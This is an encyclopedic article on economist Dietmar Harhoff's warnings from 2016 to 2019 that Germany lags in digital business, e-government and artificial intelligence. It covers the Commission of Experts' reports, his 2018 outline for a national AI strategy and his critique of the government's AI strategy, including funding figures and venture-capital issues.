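# Dietmar Harhoff's public warnings that Germany lags in digital technology and AI

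## Harhoff's role as a government adviser and his warnings on the digital economy, 2016 to 2018

Dietmar Harhoff is a German economist who studies innovation, especially patents, start-ups and how firms organise research. He is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, and from 2007 to 2019 he chaired the independent panel that advises the German government on research and innovation policy. Since 2016 he has argued in interviews, essays and speeches that Germany does good research but is slow to turn software, data and artificial intelligence (AI) into companies, products and public services.

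Harhoff trained as an engineer before turning to economics. According to his official CV, the Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb's *Prof. Dietmar Harhoff, Ph.D*, he took a degree in mechanical engineering at Dortmund in 1984, specialising in production technology, then earned a master's in public administration at Harvard and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He held a chair at Munich's Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) from 1998 until he became a Max Planck director in March 2013. Much of his research uses large collections of patent records. In a typical paper from 2025, he and three colleagues found that when a patent is invalidated after a challenge at the European Patent Office, follow-on inventions by others, measured in citations, rise by 16 percent on average.

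Harhoff also has ties to both start-ups and established machine builders, two groups that his warnings tend to contrast. He co-founded the German Accelerator, which supports start-ups, and chairs its supervisory board. From 2015 to 2019 he sat on the board of a foundation that belongs to the VDMA, the association of German machine builders.

The panel is the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, or EFI after its German name. According to EFI's *Mission statement*, the decision to set it up dates from 23 August 2006. Its members compare German research and innovation with other countries and with earlier years, and make policy proposals that do not bind the government. They have published a report every February or March since 2008. Harhoff's CV lists him as member and chair from March 2007 to April 2019. In May 2019 his employer, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition,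 announced the change of chair in *Dietmar Harhoff hands over the Chair of the Commission of Experts*. His successor was Uwe Cantner, already a member. In the same notice, Harhoff's employer gave a favorable assessment of the Commission, crediting it with influence on several policies, including the expansion of online public services and a new federal agency for disruptive innovation.

He has since led the commission that set up the new agency, SPRIND, and now belongs to the Federal Chancellor's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation, according to *Dietmar Harhoff*, a Falling Walls conference biography. The three statements below all date from his years as chair. Some of the words are his own and some are the joint work of six professors.

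### February 2016: "at best" average

On 17 February 2016 the Commission gave the Chancellor its yearly report, EFI's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2016). Presenting it, Harhoff said that German companies were at best average by international standards in their use of new digital possibilities, according to EFI's press release of the same day, *Digitale Wirtschaft* (2016).

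The comparison concerned market capitalisation, the price of a company's share multiplied by the number of its shares. In 2015 US internet companies had a combined market value of €1,159 billion, compared with €34 billion for German companies, €36 billion for South Korean ones and €3 billion for Swedish ones. The US total was 34 times the German one and almost sixteen times that of the three countries combined. The US economy was then roughly five times the size of Germany's, so relative to the size of the economy, US internet companies were still worth six or seven times as much as German ones.

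In the older information and communications industry (hardware, software, telecoms), the American companies had a market value of €3,392 billion and the German ones, led by Siemens, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, €297 billion, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Germany trailed in both branches, but the ratio was three times as large in the newer one. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, was worth more than all German companies in the two branches combined.

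The Commission cared about these valuations because they had implications for industries in which Germany was still strong, such as carmaking. An internet company that supplies drivers with navigation, music and search learns what they want and how they behave. The car itself then matters less to customers, who are willing to pay less for it, and the manufacturer may become a supplier to a mobility service run by another company. A company that brings together groups of users and earns money as the intermediary between them is called a digital platform.

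In a lecture the following year, *Ökonomische Analysen der Digitalen Transformation*, Harhoff (2017) applied the same reasoning to aircraft. A Boeing 787 produces about half a terabyte of data on a transatlantic flight. The plane maker, the engine maker, the airline, the maintenance firm and the cloud provider could all try to earn money from that data, and it is not obvious which of them will succeed. He also gave the simpler example of a networked thermostat, where whoever holds the data business can push the hardware maker out of the market or into an unattractive role as a supplier.

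These points do not depend on German firms being behind in their own use of technology. The Commission had separate evidence on that use. In a 2014 survey, 7 percent of small and medium-sized firms used big-data methods, which analyze very large and varied data sets. Another 29 percent had concrete plans to use them, and more than a third had not looked into the subject. Among large companies, 27 percent used these methods and another 42 percent had plans to. The report also included other countries' rates for cloud computing, which means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet.

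| Share of firms using cloud computing, 2014 | Small and medium-sized firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11% | 27% |
| Finland | 50% | 69% |
| Italy | 40% | 47% |
| Sweden | 39% | 62% |

In February 2016 Harhoff presented these rates as current, though they came from 2014 surveys and cloud use was spreading fast. He emphasized the gap between small and large firms, but the table also shows that even Germany's large companies used the cloud less than the small companies in each of the other three countries. The small size of many German firms therefore does not fully explain why they lagged.

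Italy's high rate of cloud use does not necessarily mean sophisticated use, since cloud computing covers everything from a bit of rented storage to complete software systems. Sweden shows that a country's firms can be eager users of digital tools even when its listed internet companies are worth next to nothing. Market capitalisation also leaves out every company without a stock market listing. On big data, "at best average" was if anything too generous to Germany, because the Commission placed it clearly below the average of the countries in the survey. Firms in India, the United States, Mexico and Britain were twice as likely as German firms to use big data methods or to plan to.

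Harhoff criticized the government more sharply. Federal policy had concentrated on Industry 4.0, the German label for factories with networked machines that make production flexible. In an interview from the same year, the Max Planck Society's *Start-ups are the main drivers of growth*, he explained that the idea was to combine the low unit costs of mass production with products tailored to individual customers. He said it had given manufacturers an impetus and had worked very well as marketing for Germany as a business location, though firms had so far put only parts of it into practice. But he objected that it made production technology more efficient and changed little else. Internet-based innovation increasingly depended on business models and how firms used their data, and he saw "a great many shortcomings" in these areas.

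The Commission argued more generally that German policymakers were "too intent on defending established German strengths", in the English version of EFI's *Report on research, innovation and technological performance in Germany 2016* (2016). Its members disliked programmes for single fields such as production or health because the skills Germany lacked, writing internet-related software and running digital business models, are the same in every field. Separate programmes each address only part of the problem, and lessons from one may never reach another. Rivalry between ministries made this worse.

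Harhoff proposed a "dual strategy" of helping German companies open up new sources of income in the internet economy and supporting the rebuilding of sectors threatened by digital competitors. He thought the government was pursuing almost only the second part, and that Industry 4.0 made sense only if the first part soon accompanied it.

The Commission recommended several fairly concrete measures. Schools and universities should teach the handling of data as a basic subject, and students in every discipline should learn to program for their own field. Small firms should get access to "business model academies". The federal start-up grant scheme, EXIST, mostly funded technically demanding projects, and the Commission wanted the government to consider start-ups with new business models too. It also renewed its call for more venture capital and a stock market segment for growing companies. The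 report did not estimate how much these proposals would narrow the gap with the United States, so readers could not tell from it whether the measures would be enough.

### November 2017: the state as a laggard

The 2016 report had also covered e-government, the handling of official business online. Harhoff returned to the subject in the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* on 1 November 2017, in an article written with Monika Schnitzer, a Munich economist and fellow member of the Commission. In *E-Government*, Harhoff and Schnitzer (2017) called Germany a developing country in this field. Germany ranked 21st for online public services in the EU's digital index. Seven years earlier, the federal, state and local governments had jointly promised to make German e-government an international benchmark by 2015.

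The two economists attributed much of the trouble to the authorities' internal systems. German authorities keep their registers (official records) in separate systems that do not exchange data, so citizens and firms have to submit the same certificates again at each office. Parents in Austria receive child benefit automatically when they register a newborn, while parents in Germany have to register the child and then apply for every benefit separately. The Commission had counted up to 15 administrative procedures around a single birth. Many online services also covered only part of the process, so users had to put some of the application on paper and then digitise it again.

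In an earlier survey, in 2016, EFI found that three of 16 important services for citizens ran online from start to finish. One of the three was the reimbursement of medical costs, which members of the statutory health insurance do not have to apply for. Most services for companies were fully digital, although firms complained that they were hard to find.

In 2016 the Commission had named Germany's federal structure as the biggest obstacle to progress. The sixteen states run public administration, and the IT Planning Council, which they and the federal government created in 2010, had too little money and authority to set common standards. For example, six states would not share the costs of the national portal for government data, and they had had no access to it since June 2015.

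In their 2017 essay, Harhoff and Schnitzer repeated the point about federalism but added that its legal side was largely solved. Since the end of 2016 the federal government had had the power to regulate access to state and local services, and the new Online Access Act (Onlinezugangsgesetz) obliged all levels of government to offer their services online within five years. They wrote that the way was clear and still nothing was happening. That was a hasty judgement on an Act that had only come into effect that year, but it placed the responsibility solely with the federal government, which could no longer blame the states. They asked for binding targets with firm deadlines and sanctions for missing them, an IT Planning Council with real decision-making power, and a sufficient and flexible budget.

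The German Economic Institute in Cologne (IW) reported in *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung in Deutschland* (2023) that only 105 of the 575 services under the Act, or 18 percent, were ready by the deadline of 31 December 2022. Opposition members of parliament put the number available nationwide in August 2023 at 127, in the question that opens the federal government's written reply, *Onlinezugangsgesetz 2.0*. The amending bill of 2023 dropped the general deadline. In its *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Änderung des Onlinezugangsgesetzes sowie weiterer Vorschriften* (2023), the digital industry association Bitkom found this understandable but asked for priorities, new deadlines and a legal right for citizens to the most important online services.

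Harhoff and Schnitzer were right that a statutory duty would not be enough, but it is harder to say whether adding sanctions would have been. The NKR, the independent council that reviews the bureaucratic burden of German laws, saw the lack of a workable mechanism for spreading a finished service across the whole country as a central reason for the failure. Fines would not have created that mechanism. Harhoff has kept working on the subject. In a survey of October 2024, he and two colleagues found that 35 percent of adults in Germany had activated the electronic function of their identity card, which lets the holder use such services securely.

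### October 2018: ninety thousand websites

By the autumn of 2018, Harhoff had his own data on how digitally advanced German firms were. Six times a year, his team used software to scan 90,000 company websites in nine countries, recording almost a thousand features of each and tracking them over time. *Die Reifeprüfung*, an article in the news magazine *Der Spiegel* (Mahler, 2018), reported his conclusion that German companies were lagging behind, "above all the small ones".

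The method has a clear advantage over the surveys of 2014. It doesn't use questionnaires, so managers cannot rate themselves too favourably, and a scan every two months catches change quickly. But a website shows only what a firm presents to the public. A machine builder with forty loyal customers may have a dreadful website and a well-networked factory. Mahler's article also gives no scores for the nine countries, so its readers could not tell whether the German lag was large or slight.

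Harhoff also said in the article that the most urgent task was to introduce the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized firms, to the new technology, and to AI above all. No website scan could establish this claim. He said these firms had grown up with established engineering and had plenty of data from their machines, but did not know what to do with it. AI had long been a problem of practical application as well as research, he said, but politicians had not yet understood this. He had hinted at the importance of application in his 2017 lecture, when he said he wanted Germany to become stronger in machine learning and AI in science and "above all" in practice. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

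In 2018 Harhoff added an explanation. He said that universities and public research funding had overspecialised in favour of the traditional industries, neglecting information technology, software and data while these grew in importance worldwide. "We were ultimately caught cold", he said of the moment when software and data became strategic. In other countries, start-ups corrected this kind of bias without anyone planning it, by moving into the new field when the old companies did not. Germany had made life rather hard for founders, so this correction did not happen there.

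He therefore called for an "industrial policy for the digital sector". The phrase is surprising from him, because the Commission he chaired held that the state should support innovation only where markets fail, and in 2016 its members had warned against programmes for favoured industries. The two positions can be reconciled if he was asking the state to correct a bias in its own funding. The state largely controls professorships and research grants, and if it has for decades financed mechanical engineering more readily than software, it already has an industrial policy. His remarks in the article do not address the harder question of whether officials who misjudged software once would do better at choosing the next field.

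Mahler also included people who were less worried. Mathias Kammüller of Trumpf, a maker of laser and sheet-metal machines, thought his company's core know-how prevented outsiders from taking over essential parts of its business. He also thought Trumpf was better placed to offer new software services because it knew the machines and the customers. This is a direct reply to the thermostat argument. The disagreement is over whether a machine builder's knowledge or a software company's is harder to acquire, and the answer may well differ between a thermostat and an industrial laser. Mahler himself treated Trumpf as an exception.

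### Are Germans just cautious?

In his 2016 Max Planck interview, Harhoff said he could not see "any convincing empirical evidence" that Germans were overcautious or particularly averse to technology. The interviewer had put to him a version of a popular explanation for Germany's lag in digital technology, that Germans distrust new technology and worry too much about their data. Harhoff agreed that unthinking scepticism is an obstacle to innovation and exists in Germany, but said it exists in other countries too.

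In his own Commission's report, the reason smaller firms gave most often for avoiding the cloud was fear of security problems, and 87 percent of respondents in Germany found it unacceptable for online applications to access personal data automatically. These findings do not contradict Harhoff, because without figures from other countries they cannot show that Germans are *unusually* anxious. The same people were also using social networks and cloud services more and more. Harhoff hoped for common European data protection rules that would reduce the uncertainty, treating caution as something that better law can ease.

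Harhoff did blame attitudes in business and politics. He said in the interview that many German companies still assumed that solutions from inside the firm would be enough for continued success, and that large corporations and politicians were slow to accept start-ups as a source of ideas. The Commission described one such firm, a manufacturer of cooking systems for commercial kitchens with about a hundred employees. It kept its price lists and manuals in digital form and gave some customer support by video, but it avoided experiments and offered no digital extras with its products. It saw digitalisation as both an opportunity and a cost. The firm was behaving like a business whose existing products still sell, rather than one afraid of technology.

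He also did not think Germany lacked people willing to take risks. There was "no shortage of talented and ambitious people" who could imagine a career in a start-up, and the Commission counted nearly 6,000 new internet companies in Berlin between 2000 and 2014. But start-ups lacked growth capital and fair treatment. The Commission complained that when the ride-hailing company Uber arrived, some regulators used consumer protection as a pretext for keeping out a new competitor.

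The best evidence for his view is probably about robots. In EFI's *Digitalisierung* (2016), the second press release of February 2016, Harhoff said that Germany was still well placed internationally in the use of industrial robots but weak in research and innovation on service robots, the fast-growing kind that work outside factories. Germany's wide use of factory robots strongly suggests that the country has no general dislike of machines. The Commission also criticised the heavy concentration of German robot use in the car industry, which overspecialisation explains much better than fear of technology does.

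## The 2018 outline for a national AI strategy

In May 2018, while the German government was working on its first national AI strategy, Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) set out what they thought it should contain in *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*. They argued mainly that funding individual research projects would not be enough and that policy should build an "AI ecosystem", their term for the network of researchers, universities, companies, start-ups and investors that AI products come from.

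Harhoff wrote the outline with Stefan Heumann, Nicola Jentzsch and Philippe Lorenz. It was published by the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank on technology policy, where Heumann sat on the management board and Harhoff on the presidium. Harhoff still chaired the Commission of Experts, which had called for a national AI strategy earlier that year, but the outline is not a Commission paper.

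### Why an ecosystem

The authors argued that nobody could predict how AI research would develop over the next five to ten years, so a government that backed one method might well back the wrong one. Their example was deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Its success was hard to foresee and came only once researchers had large amounts of data and fast graphics processors. The authors concluded that the state should let several approaches compete and make sure that companies and investors are close enough to the research to pick up whichever one works.

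The 2018 outline proposed mentoring programmes to introduce doctoral students to companies and investors early. It did not aim to turn leading professors into entrepreneurs, and other people in the network would do the selling. It also described a lively ecosystem as the best answer to the loss of researchers, because good researchers go where other good researchers and interesting companies already are.

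The government, however, told parliament in a written reply in April 2018 that Germany was well placed in AI (Deutscher Bundestag, *Konkrete Ziele und Vorhaben der Bundesregierung im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2018). It pointed to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), founded in 1988, which it called the largest AI institute in the world by turnover and staff. About 80 companies had come out of the DFKI, and its alumni held about 100 AI professorships worldwide. Harhoff and Heumann replied in a June article in *Handelsblatt* that the DFKI was no longer the unchallenged national champion. They worried that research institutes were now so busy competing for grants that everyone would lose sight of the larger task.

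The ecosystem idea extends the Commission's 2016 complaint about separate programmes for separate fields. But it covers nearly everything, from primary schools to stock market listings, and the outline neither ranked its proposals nor estimated their costs. The outline also argued that a purely German ecosystem would be too small to compete with the United States and China, and called for a Franco-German initiative because the EU as a whole would take too long. Talks with Paris about a joint AI centre had barely begun, and the two governments had not yet discussed funding.

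### The diagnosis

According to Harhoff and colleagues, Germany had traditional strengths in basic AI research, but politicians and many research institutes had reacted too slowly to machine learning. In their newspaper article, Harhoff and Heumann wrote more bluntly that politicians had slept through machine learning or dismissed it as hype.

The Commission's 2018 report counted papers at the most important AI conferences, and parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reprinted the figures in *Forschungsförderung der Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)* (2018). Between 2007–2011 and 2012–2016, the number of French papers rose by 58 percent, British by 51, American by 35 and Chinese by about 26, while the German number hardly changed. Over the whole decade, Germany still produced about as many papers as Britain, France or China.

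Paper counts are a rough measure, though. Canada's output did not grow either, yet other researchers cited Canadian papers unusually often. Harhoff and his co-authors gave the Vector Institute in Toronto as an example of how to attract talent.

Researchers were also leaving for laboratories run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which offered much the same academic freedom as a university and often far better pay. These laboratories were especially attractive to postdocs, the young scientists from whom a country would otherwise recruit its next professors. The companies also had more data and better hardware than any university, so universities could not have matched them by raising pay alone.

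German companies did little to keep these people. With few exceptions, large companies had no serious plans for bringing AI into their research. In many firms, AI projects never got beyond the pilot phase, often because nobody could coordinate the technology, the strategy and the departments. The authors proposed training "AI architects" to do this. They expected the Mittelstand, which was already behind on digital tools, to fall further back.

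Finally, the hardware came from abroad. Deep learning needs chips that perform many calculations at once, especially graphics processors (GPUs). American manufacturers dominated the market, and Chinese ones were catching up fast. The authors listed one German company among the European suppliers. European users of machine learning already relied on computing power rented from American cloud services. The authors did not consider this a problem as long as that power remained available and affordable.

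They had a recent reason to doubt that it would. In April 2018 the US Department of Commerce banned exports of American chips and other components to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms supplier, over its handling of violations of the Iran sanctions. President Trump then linked the ban to his trade dispute with China. The authors wrote that the EU would be very vulnerable if governments started to use technology exports as leverage. They said only that a strategy must secure access to the best hardware, without making a concrete proposal such as a public computing centre for researchers and start-ups.

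### €27 million a year

Harhoff and his co-authors also estimated the federal government's spending on AI research. They added €77 million for machine learning and €30 million for the DFKI, then spread the total of €107 million over about four years, which gives roughly €27 million a year. At €80,000 per person, that would pay for about 335 researchers.

The figures come from the government's reply to parliament, which also gives the duration of each programme. Dividing each sum by its programme's duration gives a slightly more exact result.

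| Federal programme | Total | Running time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning: training and research projects | €17m | May 2017 – June 2021 | €4m |
| Machine learning: competence centres | €30m | Oct 2017 – June 2021 | €8m |
| Machine learning: automated data analysis | €30m | Oct 2017 – June 2021 | €8m |
| DFKI | €30m | Jan 2018 – Dec 2022 | €6m |
| *Sum used in the outline* | *€107m* | | *€26m* |
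| PAiCE (digital technologies for business) | €50m | Oct 2016 – June 2020 | €13m |
| Smart Service Welt I | €50m | Jan 2016 – May 2019 | €15m |
| Smart Service Welt II | €50m | Feb 2018 – March 2021 | €16m |

The DFKI funding runs for five years rather than four, so it comes to €6 million a year instead of €7.5 million. But two of the three machine learning programmes run for slightly less than four years, so the total falls by less than €1 million a year. The total depends far more on what counts as AI research. The government listed the last three programmes as related to AI, and counting them in full would raise the 2018 figure to about €70 million. Harhoff and his co-authors left them out because AI was not their focus. They noted that the description of PAiCE mentions neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning. That is a fair reason not to count the full €150 million, though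 some of it probably did pay for AI.

Their estimate also excludes the ordinary budgets of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer institutes, the German Research Foundation, private foundations and the states. Baden-Württemberg alone had promised €100 million over several years for Cyber Valley, a research network around Stuttgart and Tübingen. The €27 million is therefore a reasonable lower bound for federal spending specifically on AI, but it does not measure Germany's total AI spending.

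The authors also wrote that Germany very probably spent less on AI research than Britain or France. They said that no comparable international figures existed, and called the claim a "begründete Vermutung", a reasoned conjecture. It may well have been right. The faster growth in French and British conference papers is consistent with it, but the number of papers can rise for other reasons, such as a few good appointments. The Commission's examples of foreign spending plans included a €4.2 billion fund in the Chinese city of Tianjin and €780 million in South Korea, but these figures don't show how much Britain or France spent. The Commission added that many of the plans announced abroad had not yet come to anything.

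The summary at the front of the same paper states without this caution that Germany lags in research spending. In the July English version, *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) wrote that "it is safe to say" that the German government spent less than Britain or France. They had added no British or French budget figures and had removed the sentence about missing international figures.

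A single institute would have been a better comparison. The researchers behind ELLIS, a plan for a European network of AI laboratories, wanted €100 million to set up each site and up to €30 million a year to run it. At the upper figure, one site would have cost more per year than the entire federal estimate of €27 million. This shows how small the federal estimate was compared with what leading scientists thought they needed, though not that Germany was behind France.

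By autumn the public warnings had become more dramatic. On 2 October 2018 Harhoff's employer, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, announced a television report that included an interview with him (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The headline described Germany's prosperity and future as at risk, a warning the notice attributes to unnamed "experts". In May Harhoff himself had used milder language, warning that falling behind in AI threatened the competitiveness of previously successful companies in the medium and long term.

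### Grants, returnees and data

The outline's first remedy was more research money, awarded by competition. It praised the American system, in which federal departments set up agencies that invite companies to develop a particular technology and fund only those with a convincing product and business model. Continued funding for prototypes should depend on signs of commercial use. Funding for basic research should not, and the outline warned that it would be fatal to fund only known applications. The two rules are compatible as long as officials can tell the two kinds of project apart, which is not always easy in AI, where basic research often has immediate uses.

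The outline suggested a "100 returnees programme" to counter the loss of researchers. Federal money would help universities recruit outstanding scientists from abroad, with priority for AI and other strategic fields. At the outline's rate of €80,000 per person, a hundred people would cost €8 million a year, close to a third of the federal AI estimate, and a star researcher from Google would cost much more. The outline expressed doubt that single measures could reverse the trend.

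Their most original proposal was a shared data pool that only firms supplying data could query. Machine learning needs many examples, and a medium-sized machine builder has only those from its own machines. If twenty such firms pooled their data, each could train a better system. The rule was meant to stop firms from using the others' data while withholding their own, which would leave the pool empty if they all did it. Credit bureaus have worked this way for decades, with banks reporting on their borrowers in order to see other banks' reports. Jentzsch had written a book on credit reporting, so the idea may be hers more than Harhoff's, though he and Heumann repeated the call for data pools in their newspaper article.

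The authors warned that competitors who exchange data can also use it to coordinate prices, and that a dominant company could combine the pool with its own data and pull further ahead. They suggested charging large firms more and selling real-time data at a higher price than coarser data. Firms would have to state in writing beforehand what they wanted to analyse, and those that broke the rules would be excluded and publicly named.

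Strict reciprocity has a drawback they did not discuss. A new start-up has no data to contribute, so the rule would shut out the companies the ecosystem was supposed to help. Selling access to outsiders would solve this but weaken the incentive to contribute.

In the 2018 outline, Harhoff and his co-authors did not expect Europe to win a race for the largest data sets, partly because companies elsewhere could use personal data in ways that the EU's data protection regulation forbids. They recommended that Germany concentrate on data from machines, on data quality and on AI that needs little data. They also wanted research funding to give special priority to systems that needed far fewer examples than neural networks to perform at least as well.

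The later rise of large language models has put this last recommendation in the most doubt. Developers trained these models on a large part of the text on the internet, with enormous computing power, and the models outperformed most systems designed to need little data. Hardly anyone foresaw this in 2018. The hope of needing less data was partly met, since a company can now adapt a large model to its own task with a handful of examples. But German users still depend on another company, usually American or Chinese, to train the model first. The outline did say that deep learning would likely stay important and that competition should decide between methods. In a box on the social consequences of AI, the outline described OpenAI, then a non-profit organisation, and recommended its charter as food for thought.

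The idea of data pools has held up better, because readings from a milling machine are not on the internet and no language model has been trained on them. In hindsight, the 2018 outline is weakest on hardware, where it clearly identified the dependence but proposed almost nothing to address it.

### Test labs and indicators

The outline called for state-funded laboratories where Mittelstand firms could try out AI cheaply. The first experiment is the hardest for a company with a hundred employees to justify, because it would have to hire a specialist and buy equipment before knowing whether the technology is useful. A shared lab covers most of that cost. One model was an EU-supported test farm run by a university in Pisa, where small agricultural firms could try robots. Universities of applied sciences, which already work closely with regional companies, would provide advice and training.

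Large models have weakened the case for these labs too, since anyone with a browser can now experiment with AI for a few euros. Connecting it to a firm's own machines and records is still difficult, and the outline had observed that AI projects tend to fail after the pilot phase. A lab makes pilots cheaper but doesn't help much with the work that follows, so the proposal for AI architects was probably more useful.

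They also suggested that the government measure its progress by tracking the number of leading researchers coming to Germany, AI patents, papers at major conferences, venture capital, new companies, and the number and growth of firms with strong AI skills. They set no target for any of these, which made it hard to say later whether a strategy had failed. The Bundesregierung (2019), Germany's federal government, published some figures of this kind a year after adopting its strategy. It reported 214 AI start-ups in June 2019, 62 percent more than a year earlier, with 86 of them in Berlin and 57 in Munich. This count doesn't show how large the companies were, and Harhoff was more worried about the growth of start-ups than about their number.

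### Growth capital and exits

Harhoff and colleagues wrote that Germany had too little venture capital to turn AI research into products. Venture capital is money that investors put into young, risky companies in return for a share of ownership. In June, Harhoff and Heumann added that the supply had improved, but that companies still ran short once they had used up their initial funding and needed larger sums to grow.

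The outline called for better investment incentives and public venture capital funds focused on AI. The state development bank KfW would have to rethink its strategy and invest more in start-ups, both early on and as they grow. In their article, Harhoff and Heumann also recommended considering a "Deutschland-Fonds" on the Danish model, which would steer more private capital to young companies.

They gave no figures for the shortage. AI start-ups attracted 12 percent of all private equity investment worldwide in the first half of 2018, up from 3 percent in 2011, according to the OECD's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Gesellschaft*. If German AI companies could not find capital that year, a general lack of interest in AI was not the reason. Five of the seven outside experts whom the authors thank for their help ran or financed technology companies, so they knew the problem at first hand but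 also stood to gain from public money for it.

More public money would not have been enough, because investors also need to be able to sell their shares, either on the stock market or to a company that buys the whole business. Start-ups rarely pay dividends, so almost all of a fund's return comes from these sales, known as exits.

If a fund puts €5 million into each of ten start-ups for a fifth of each, and nine fail, it has to sell its share of the tenth at a company valuation of €250 million to get its €50 million back. If a foreign group buys the tenth company early for €100 million, the fund receives €20 million and loses €30 million overall. If the company can instead go public and grow to be worth €1 billion, the fund's share is worth €200 million. Investors make this calculation beforehand, and where large exits are rare, they invest less or go elsewhere. Start-ups then lack the capital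 to grow, so they accept early offers, which keeps exits small.

Harhoff had wanted for some time to break this circle by making it easier for start-ups to go public. In a 2016 interview with the Max Planck Society, he said that American start-ups could raise growth capital this way, that it was "all but impossible in Germany", and that the country needed a suitable stock market segment as soon as possible. In 2018 he and Heumann were a little more hopeful. They cited NFon, the first company backed by the seed fund High-Tech Gründerfonds to list successfully in Germany, which showed that a listing was possible, though one case is little evidence that it was common.

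Most start-ups never reach the stock market and exit through a takeover instead. Harhoff and colleagues complained that established foreign companies often bought successful German and European firms very early, with the risk that jobs and profits would eventually move abroad. Harhoff and Heumann put part of the blame on German corporations, which dabbled with start-ups in their accelerator programmes but shied away from committing large sums. More German bidders would have kept some of the companies in the country and raised the price of all of them.

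The corporations had a reason besides timidity for their reluctance, since a board that expects an acquisition to fail is right to bid low. Harhoff had said in 2016 that integrating a start-up into a large company is complex and often fails, and that companies in other regions had more experience with it.

The outline also called for a European discussion about protecting important technology companies from foreign takeovers, especially by buyers from countries such as China that restrict takeovers of their own firms. There may be good security reasons for this, but every excluded bidder lowers the price a start-up can expect, and so the return that attracts investors. Protection would therefore work against the stronger exits that the outline also demanded. This conflict would be milder if German companies were willing to buy start-ups or if young firms could list on the stock market, which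 is a good reason to fix those two problems first.

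## The 2019 speech on the government's AI strategy

The German government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018, six months after Harhoff and his co-authors published their outline. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, his keynote at the German Research Summit in Berlin on 19 March 2019, Harhoff called the strategy a first plan that covered the main points systematically but left too much vague. He spoke as chair of the Commission of Experts, a month before his term ended. The Commission co-organised the summit, which brings together about 400 people from politics, business and research each year, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition.

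### Prediction machines

Harhoff began by proposing a less emotional name for AI systems, "prediction machines", a term used by the Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb because the systems turn large amounts of data into reliable forecasts in a particular context. Prediction here includes classification, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Harhoff said these machines could not yet judge complex situations and were still far from human intelligence. That was a fair description of the image and speech recognition of 2019, but it fits later systems much less well.

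The name comes with an economic argument that AI had made predictions much cheaper, so people wanted more of them, which raised the value of the things and people that complement the technology. If software can read an X-ray for a few cents, hospitals will order more X-rays and need more doctors to decide on treatment. The argument holds only as long as the software cannot also decide on treatment, so Harhoff's calm about jobs rested partly on his view of what AI could do.

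Harhoff told the summit that there was no scientific basis for expecting a catastrophe in the labour market, but that nobody could say which scenario would come about. He did expect the demand for labour to change in both kind and amount. Following the American economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, he described a race between technology and education systems rather than between people and machines. In the organisers' press release, the Stifterverband's *Forschungsgipfel 2019* (2019), he names further training and retraining as a central question for politicians and companies.

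He also cited an estimate, from a study he called "not untypical" but did not name, that AI would add about 10 percent to German GDP by 2030, or roughly €400 billion in that year. He said that exact estimates did not exist, but then presented the sum as something Germany would either have or not have, which goes further than the estimate allows. A country that buys all its AI abroad still becomes more productive by using it, so only part of the €400 billion could depend on German policy.

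### A hundred professors and €3 billion

Harhoff's main complaint was that the strategy set very detailed targets, such as 100 new professorships and 12 centres, but also had vague passages that urgently needed more precision. It had no timetable for carrying out its measures.

Three weeks earlier, when the Commission presented its 2019 report, he had already attacked one of the detailed targets, the 100 professorships. In an interview with the newspaper *Die Welt*, reprinted in the Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb's *Medienspiegel Übergabe des Jahresgutachtens 2019 der Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI)* (2019), he called the target "completely illusory" because the market for AI researchers was overfished. He wanted the government to create the posts in stages, together with groups for younger researchers, and to recruit students from Asia and Africa for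 training in Germany. Otherwise, a single wave of professors would pass through the system and leave nothing lasting. He also said that AI was no longer rocket science and that medium-sized firms could already use it, but that the strategy was especially vague about how to get it to them. When asked about the most urgent task for German policy, he named the energy transition, not AI.

The Commission jointly made similar criticisms. According to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, its members objected that the government had described the state of German AI research without evidence or data. They wanted the money to go to existing centres instead of twelve new ones, and proposed 1,000 doctoral grants for international students over five years.

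The professorships were not illusory, but they took time. After a year, Bitkom (2019) complained that universities had advertised only 30 of them. The Bundesregierung later reported that 28 were filled, and according to a question in the Deutscher Bundestag, the number reached 100 on 6 May 2022, three and a half years after the strategy. The posts therefore came in stages, much as Harhoff had wanted. The total is a poor measure of the quality of the appointments, which the Commission had also doubted. According to the Bundesregierung (2025), twenty of the later appointments were Humboldt professorships, a well-funded prize for leading researchers from abroad. The same reply describes three new graduate schools for AI, which had supported 420 master's and doctoral students by the end of 2025. That is well short of 1,000 doctoral grants, though other programmes also pay for doctorates.

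The government moved towards the Commission's position on the centres. In March 2021 the research ministry announced long-term funding for the five existing AI competence centres, according to the moderator of the Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021).

Harhoff was most sarcastic about the budget. The Commission considered the announced €3 billion adequate but not lavish. But news reports in the days before the summit suggested that only €500 million of it was new and the rest would come from existing budgets. Harhoff asked where the other €2.5 billion would come from, whether the government could really just end the projects whose budgets would supply it, and why the strategy had not explained the financing. He said the government risked giving the impression of Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them.

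The €500 million was only the first instalment. By March 2024 the government had provided €3.5 billion in additional money, according to the Bundesregierung (2024). This included €500 million in each of the budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and €2 billion from the pandemic stimulus package. In December 2020 the government had also raised the planned total to €5 billion.

| Federal AI strategy, position in March 2024 | Amount |
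|---|---|
| Announced in 2018 | €3.0bn |
| Announced in 2020 | €5.0bn |
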